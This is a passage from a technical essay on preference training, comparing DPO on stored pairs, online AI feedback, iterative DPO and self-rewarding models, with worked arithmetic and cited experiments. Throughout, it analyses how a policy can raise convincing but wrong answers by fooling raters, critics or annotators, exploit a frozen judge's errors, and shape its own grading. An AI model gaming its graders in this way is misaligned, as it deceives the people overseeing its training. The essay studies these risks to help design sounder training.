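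It did not vary the time limits either. The evaluators had three minutes, but most people would need about 15 to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, which is roughly 3,700 words. More time would very likely have helped them, since the dataset's official answers come from groups of three to five people working without a time limit.

However, careful labels do not help much if the reward model can't use them. The first QuALITY reward model was trained on labels from evaluators who had no time limit, yet the policy trained on it produced the largest rise in false positives, 24.1 points. Because this reward model was not given the passages, it could not learn what those evaluators had checked.

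The most encouraging evidence supports giving raters and reward models the information they lack. White lines in a video were enough to let raters see what the gripper was doing, and adding the full passages was the main reason accuracy rose in the corrected QuALITY run. Both changes depended on someone first working out what was missing. They were simpler than finding better judges, though the longer passages made training considerably more expensive.

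Where developers can check answers directly, they can reward correctness and avoid the raters' weaknesses altogether. But this reward gives no credit for better explanations, so people may still be unable to tell when the model is right. Evaluators often found explanations from the QuALITY model trained on correctness unconvincing and marked themselves unsure.

### When an AI assistant adds a path

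Developers can also give raters an AI assistant. Wen and colleagues list forms of help such as written critiques, generated test cases and debates between models. They note that most studies of these methods do not test them on subtle, misleading errors, though a 2022 study of AI-written critiques did. There is therefore the least evidence about answers like D, where raters need help most.

We can at least calculate how often a critic would have to expose D's mistake. Suppose raters prefer D to A 20% of the time when a critique exposes the mistake and 70% of the time when it doesn't. For D to lose ground to A, the critic would have to expose the mistake more than 40% of the time. At 50%, raters would prefer D in 45% of comparisons, and the odds of D relative to A would shrink by about a third per round.

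Whether the assistant creates a new path depends on when it is used and who writes the critique. If raters finish all their labels before training begins, the policy can't influence them through the assistant any more than it can directly. With repeated rounds, the policy's outputs already reach the raters, and the assistant adds a second route:

output → critique → rater's judgment → label → next reward model

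An output can now mislead the critic as well as the rater, just as it can mislead an AI judge. Suppose one version of D gets past the critic 50% of the time and another 90%. Raters would prefer the first version to A in 45% of comparisons and the second in 65%. The next round of training would multiply the second version's odds against the first by about five. The critic would still reduce the number of misleading answers, but those that remained would increasingly be ones it couldn't catch.

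The policy in training has a more direct path to raters if it also writes the critiques, because it then supplies both the answer and the evidence that raters use to judge it. If training rewards critiques because raters found them convincing, it can reinforce misleading critiques just as it can reinforce misleading answers. A separate, frozen critic avoids this. Developers can train it in advance on answers with known errors and reward it for finding those errors rather than for being persuasive.

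### Ignoring effects that run through people

Farquhar and colleagues propose a way to remove an incentive while leaving the path in place. They start from what they call delicate state, a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose, such as a person's preferences. Write U(a, z) for the utility of action a when the delicate state is z, and z(a) for the state that a would bring about. An ordinary agent maximises U(a, z(a)). Under a path-specific objective, the agent instead maximises

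U(a, z(ā))

where ā is a default action. The agent gets no credit for changing the delicate state, because the calculation always uses the state that the default action would have produced.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is standing in the way of the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. Suppose instead that the person's position is the delicate state, and the calculation assumes that the person stays in the way. Pushing then earns nothing, so the agent takes the long route. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent will take the short route.

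They also tested the idea on simulated recommendation systems, with users who became more interested in the topics they saw. Using path-specific objectives to remove the incentive to change users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random.

For human ratings, the result depends on which node we treat as delicate. If we choose the rater's judgment of the answer, the method removes the learning signal, because every answer would get the judgment that the default answer would have received. If we choose the rater's lasting standards, the objective makes more sense. Developers would score each answer as a rater would have judged it before long exposure to the policy. In practice they might use newly recruited raters or a reward model trained beforehand. Farquhar and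 colleagues class a frozen preference model as a special case of their method in which the delicate state stays fixed.

Full path-specific objectives are harder to apply. Developers have to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is difficult for beliefs, and they generally can't estimate effects over several steps from experiments without further assumptions. Even a perfect version would not have helped the evaluators in the 2024 study. The rewards there were already fixed, so the policies gained nothing from changing anyone's standards. D's advantage comes from a mistake that raters make even when their standards haven't changed, so a path-specific objective that protects those standards would not remove the mistake from the reward.

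## Direct preference optimization on fresh outputs, and models that judge themselves

A policy trained with DPO on stored labels cannot influence its feedback because the labels are already fixed. The DPO loss does not itself prevent such influence. It needs only a prompt, two answers and a judgment of which is better, so developers can keep the loss and change who writes the answers, when they are labelled and whether the labeller stays the same during training.

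| Method | Who writes the answers | When labelling happens | Labeller | Path that DPO on stored pairs lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored pairs | Usually an earlier model | Before training | People or a model | None |
| Online AI feedback | The current policy | At every training step | A separate, frozen language model | To the verdicts on its own answers |
| Iterative DPO | The latest round's policy | Between rounds | A frozen preference model | To the next round's labels |
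| Self-rewarding training | The latest round's policy | Between rounds | The same policy | To the next round's labels and the next scoring rule |

### An annotator that reads every answer

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, moved the labelling into the training loop. At each step the policy writes two answers to a prompt, a separate language model (the annotator) picks the better one, and the DPO loss updates the policy on that pair. The graph is

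policy → two answers → annotator's verdict → next update of the policy

annotator's weights and instructions → annotator's verdict

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the objective as the ordinary DPO loss, averaged over pairs sampled from the current policy instead of stored pairs. The policy affects this loss through its probabilities, which enter the formula, and through its samples, which supply the pairs. If the gradient passed through both, the policy could lower its loss by writing pairs that it already ranks correctly, such as one good answer and one terrible one. Guo and colleagues block the gradient through sampling and labelling, so each update treats the pair and its label as fixed.

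An answer that fools the annotator still gains probability when the gradient is blocked, because the update raises the probability of whichever answer the annotator prefers. Suppose the annotator, like the earlier raters, prefers D, the wrong but convincing answer, to the correct answer A 70% of the time. If sampling reaches every answer, the policy that minimizes the loss is the same one reinforcement learning would aim for, and D's probability rises from 1% to about 7%. In terms of the model's influence on its feedback, online DPO is therefore much more like reinforcement learning with a fixed AI judge than like DPO on stored pairs.

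An experiment on length shows how closely the policy follows the annotator. When Guo and colleagues told the annotator to prefer answers that were "helpful and short", the average answer shrank from about 120 tokens to about 90, and human quality scores fell from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.72. With "helpful and very short", the average fell to about 40 tokens and the score to 3.26. The starting model scored 3.19. They changed only the annotator's instructions, so an unintended bias in the annotator could presumably reach the policy in the same way. Without any instruction about length, online DPO produced much longer answers than the other methods, though people still rated them higher than other methods' answers of similar length.

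*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) criticises the method for reducing the annotator's judgment to a binary verdict, and has the annotator give scores instead. Scores carry more information, but the model can still influence its feedback in the same way.

### Rounds with a frozen preference model

Consulting a large annotator at every step is expensive, so developers often work in rounds. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop that Xiong and colleagues formalised in 2023. It follows the same cycle as repeated rounds of human ratings, except that DPO trains the policy directly on the accumulated comparisons.

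Ideally people would give the verdicts. Dong and colleagues could not afford that, so they trained a preference model on public comparisons and used it instead. For two rounds the graph is

π₁ → answers → preference model's verdicts → labels → π₂

public comparisons → preference model's weights → preference model's verdicts

The policy's answers affect the next round's labels but not the preference model's weights. The policy can therefore find and exploit the preference model's errors, as it can in reinforcement learning with a frozen reward model. Another round does not correct these errors, because its new labels come from the same preference model and contain no new human judgment.

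Those errors can be common where answers are hard to tell apart. On the benchmark RewardBench, the preference model based on Llama-3-8B chose the right answer in 98.3% of ordinary chat comparisons but only 65.8% of the hard ones. Dong and colleagues conjecture that the approach works because a reward model usually generalises better than a policy trained on the same data. If so, developers can benefit from that better generalisation by having the reward model judge fresh answers that aren't in the stored comparisons.

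### Stored and fresh answers under the same loss

In Guo and colleagues' main experiment, the policy was a small PaLM 2 model and the annotator a large one. Human evaluators preferred online DPO's summaries in 63.7% of comparisons and ordinary DPO's in 7.7%, with the rest tied. Online DPO also won 58.6% to 20.2% on helpfulness and 60.3% to 3.8% on harmlessness. When Gemini Pro judged the models throughout training, ordinary DPO's win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps while online DPO's kept rising.

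These results do not isolate the value of fresh answers, because the offline policy learned from stored human labels while the online policy learned from a much larger model's labels. When Guo and colleagues used an annotator as small as the policy, online DPO won only 35.8% of comparisons with offline DPO as judged by Gemini Pro, compared with 82.1% when the annotator was large. Human evaluators gave the small-annotator version and offline DPO similar scores, 3.41 and 3.46. Much of online DPO's gain must therefore have come from the larger annotator.

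Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. Like Gao and colleagues, they replaced human raters with a gold model. They used an 11-billion-parameter model to label four public datasets, and trained the offline policy directly on these labels. For the online policy, they trained a smaller proxy model on the same labels and used it to compare the policy's fresh answers. They trained both policies with IPO, a close relative of DPO with a squared loss, so the policies differed only in where their preference pairs came from.

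At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policy generally won more comparisons according to the gold model, and it peaked higher on all four datasets. The design arguably favoured the offline policy, because its labels came straight from the gold model and the researchers tried many training settings for it but only one for the online policy. Both policies eventually got worse with further training. The proxy's accuracy also fell as the online policy moved away from the proxy's training data, so fresh answers did not prevent over-optimisation of a frozen labeller.

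Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations for the online advantage. They saved every pair from an online run and confirmed that offline training on those pairs, in their original order, reproduced the run. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared, even though the answers and labels were the same. Light shuffling did not hurt performance at first. On data from Chatbot Arena, even training on fully shuffled pairs came close to the online result.

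High-quality answers did not close the gap either. When the final online policy wrote both answers in every pair and the gold model labeled them, offline training on these pairs barely improved the starting model. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked better. Labels seem to help when they cover answers that the policy is likely to write at that stage of training.

These experiments used older models, mostly with 770 million parameters. The gap between shuffled and online data was smaller with larger policies on two of three tasks, and shuffling mattered much less with a loss that only imitated the winner of each pair. How much the order matters may therefore depend on the loss and the size of the model.

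Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) find in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that fresh sampling helps most when the reference policy seldom writes the best answers. If it already writes them often, imitating good stored answers can be enough. They also find that losses that actively lower the probability of bad answers, as DPO does, have a separate benefit that adds to that of fresh sampling.

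For example, suppose an excellent answer has a probability of 0.1% under the reference policy. About 2 of 1,000 stored pairs would include it. If a labeller rates it two points of reward above the alternatives and β is 0.5, one round of training raises its probability to about 5%. Roughly 98 of the next 1,000 freshly sampled pairs then include it, which can give the labeller many more chances to test it. The same arithmetic applies to any rare answer that the labeller overrates by two points.

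### The coverage argument

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the gap in terms of coverage, meaning how well the distribution behind the dataset represents the answers a policy might write. They assume that the reference policy wrote the stored answers. Global coverage then requires a constant C such that, for every possible policy,

π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ≤ C for every prompt and answer

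If an answer has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, C must be at least a million, because some possible policy always writes that answer. If the reference policy never writes an answer, no finite C is large enough.

Let ε be the average squared error of DPO's implicit reward on answers from the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that, with global coverage, DPO falls short of the best possible objective value by at most an amount proportional to C√ε. Without global coverage, no such guarantee is possible. Their counterexample has three possible answers, and the reference policy writes only the first two.

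Suppose those two answers both have a reward of zero, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. With β at 0.5, a DPO policy might underestimate both slightly, with an implicit reward of −0.05 for each. Each answer's probability then falls by a factor of e^(−0.1), to about 45%, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer, which the dataset never contained. The error on the stored data is tiny, but the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite because the reference policy gives the third answer zero probability.

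Reinforcement learning needs less coverage because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own answers. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the trained policy's average score can exceed the reference policy's by at most 2R. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the full objective as the reference policy, which pays no penalty, so its own penalty cannot exceed that gain:

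β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ 2R, and therefore KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ 2R/β

Coverage then matters only for policies within this distance of the reference. In the example with four answers, if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.5, training can multiply the odds of C, the string no person would write, by at most e⁴. This would raise C's probability from 1% to about 36%. DPO on comparisons between A and B could raise it to 89% without increasing the loss.

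The limit on KL divergence is loose when β is small. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, it allows a divergence of 40, and Song and colleagues note that a policy with bounded divergence can still make a particular answer exponentially more likely than the reference policy does. In practice, policies do move far from the starting model. Dong and colleagues cite an average probability ratio between the two of more than e²⁵, about 70 billion, from the training of Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant. It is implausible that answers from the starting model would cover such a policy well.

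The shuffling experiment is consistent with this explanation, even though shuffled data cover everything the online policy wrote. The data need to cover the answers of the policy being trained, and a policy that learns from shuffled pairs may drift towards answers that the online policy never wrote. Only fresh samples are certain to cover its answers as it changes. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Song and colleagues tested this account, and the latter left methods with fresh labels to future work.

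### Fresh samples without fresh labels

The theory compares DPO with reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on the same stored comparisons. Its advantage for reinforcement learning therefore needs fresh answers but no fresh human labels. Song and colleagues used this to design HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on the policy's current answers. The new arrow bypasses the labeller:

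policy → fresh answers → KL penalty → next update of the policy

The penalty depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to each answer. No judge evaluates the fresh answers, so the policy cannot gain from fooling one.

| Model trained to summarise | Method | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
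| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO did better in both cases while staying closer to the reference policy, though its win rates remained below those reported for PPO. So developers can get part of the benefit of fresh samples without sending them to a labeller. However, the penalty discourages C because the reference policy seldom produces it, so it would discourage an equally rare excellent answer just as much.

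A labeller can tell B and C apart. If a policy gives C a probability of 89%, about 196 of 1,000 fresh pairs would compare C with another answer. For a label that prefers B to C, the factor that scales the DPO update would be about 0.97, nearly twice its starting value. Fresh labels would therefore quickly lower C's probability.

Fresh labels would also reward D if the labeller found it convincing. They let the policy influence its own feedback, and whether they are worth that risk depends on which errors the labeller can recognise. They are clearly worth it for gibberish like C, but for persuasive mistakes, a labeller the policy can influence may be worse than stored labels from people who had time to check.

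### One model as author and judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model to write answers and grade them. They argued that a frozen reward model limits how far training can improve a policy, and that a judge that improves along with the policy might raise that limit.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers. This produced the first model, M₁. It wrote four answers to each of a set of new prompts and graded each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers paired the answers with the highest and lowest average grades, discarded ties and trained M₂ on the pairs with DPO. M₂ then wrote and graded the answers for M₃. The graph is

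Mₜ's weights → answers → grades → labels → Mₜ₊₁'s weights

Mₜ's weights → grades

Mₜ₊₁'s weights → next answers and next grades

The last line has no counterpart in the other methods. Because the model writes and grades with the same weights, any update that changes its writing can also change its grading. The learning process is riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, because the expected scoring rule in later rounds depends on what the policy did in earlier ones.

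As with rounds of human ratings, no update credits the model for its effect on later grades, so it has no incentive to rig its own grading. Inflating every grade would not help either, because only the order of the answers matters. If M₂ added half a point to each grade, the pairs would stay the same, except where the maximum of 5 created ties. A preference for a particular style does affect the order, so the new labels favour that style, and training on them may strengthen the preference in the next judge.

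| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| M₂ | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| M₃ | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

Later models were better at following instructions, according to both win rates judged by GPT-4 and a small blind evaluation by the researchers. The models' grades also agreed more with human rankings, although training included no new grading examples after M₁. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became a better judge because grading is itself an instruction-following task. But the models improved little in mathematics and logical reasoning, and accuracy on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K fell from 60.3% for M₁ to 57.7% for M₃.

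Answers became 42% longer in the first self-rewarding round and 64% longer in the second. Either a judge that increasingly favours long answers or the larger training set in the second round (6,942 pairs instead of 3,964) would explain this acceleration. The agreement figures can't show which explanation is right, because the test answers were written by people and don't show how the model grades its own style. GPT-4 may also favour long answers, so some of the measured improvement could come from length alone.

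### Labels from the policy's own probabilities

A model can also judge answers without producing a written grade. *SAIL* (2026), a paper on training image generators, mentions methods that reuse a DPO model's implicit reward to label data for its next training round. The worry that a DPO policy controls its own scoring rule does apply to these methods.

Suppose a first round of training on reward r turns π₀ into π₁, with π₁ proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). The implicit reward of π₁ then equals r plus a term that depends only on the prompt. If developers use this implicit reward to label new pairs and make π₁ the new reference policy, the second round multiplies each answer's odds by the same factor as the first. The new labels add no information, so any error in r grows uncorrected, as it would if the same misled raters had labelled another batch. If the first round raised D from 1% to 7%,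 the second would raise it to about 33%.

Tang and colleagues used each policy's implicit reward to rank pairs of its own answers, and none of the policies did significantly better than chance. If a policy is trained on labels it produces this way, those labels may be little better than noise.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a still simpler loop, in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current policy and each round starts from that policy as the reference. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

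πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ πₜ(y | x) · exp(log πₜ(y | x) / β) = πₜ(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

Each round raises every probability to the same power and rescales. With β = 0.5, that power is 3. In the four-answer example, C and D almost vanish after one round because cubing 1% leaves one in a million. A starts at 50% and B at 48%, and A's share grows to 53%, 59%, 75% and 96% over four rounds.

The loop made the correct answer, A, nearly certain because A was already the most probable answer. If B had started at 50% and A at 48%, the same loop would have made B nearly certain. The procedure makes a model more consistent, which improves accuracy on questions where its most probable answer is correct and reduces it on the others. It could be useful when a model's most probable answer is correct but the model doesn't give it reliably.

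### Outside checks over many rounds

Three rounds are too few to show whether a model that judges itself keeps improving, levels off or drifts towards its own preferences. Yuan and colleagues expect the improvement to level off in realistic settings. They also leave open whether reward hacking can occur in their training loop.

Research on models that retrain on their own text gives some reason to expect drift. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's initial biases if the model learns from examples roughly as a Bayesian reasoner would. The paper fine-tunes on 50,000 passages per generation and argues that a sample this large slows the amplification without eliminating it. No judge chooses between outputs in those experiments. A good judge could counteract the model's biases, but it would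 add to any that it shared.

Developers have tried to improve how a model judges its own answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, whose developers argued that a judge that stops improving leads to saturated feedback and reward hacking. They have the model grade its own grading and train it on those verdicts, with steps to limit the preference for long answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model compare individual steps of a mathematical solution, which might help where Yuan and colleagues saw little gain. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses a judging prompt with instructions to ignore the length and order of the answers. These changes may well make the grades more careful, but the same weights produce the answer, its grade and the check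 on that grade, so a mistaken belief in those weights can still affect all three.

Despite its name, Yuan and colleagues' own loop relied partly on outside judgments. They kept a grading example for training M₁, the first judge, only if its scores agreed with human rankings. During DPO they saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and used Claude 2, a model from another company, to compare each checkpoint's answers with the previous one's and decide when to stop. This could end a round that had begun to make the answers worse. The experiment does not show what would have happened without the human rankings and Claude 2.

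As a further check, developers could have M₃ and a frozen copy of M₁ grade the same pairs of M₃'s answers, then ask people with enough time and information to judge the pairs on which the two models disagree. If people mostly agreed with M₃, the judge would have improved. If they mostly agreed with M₁, and M₃ had mostly chosen the longer answers, self-training would have made the judge worse at grading its own style.
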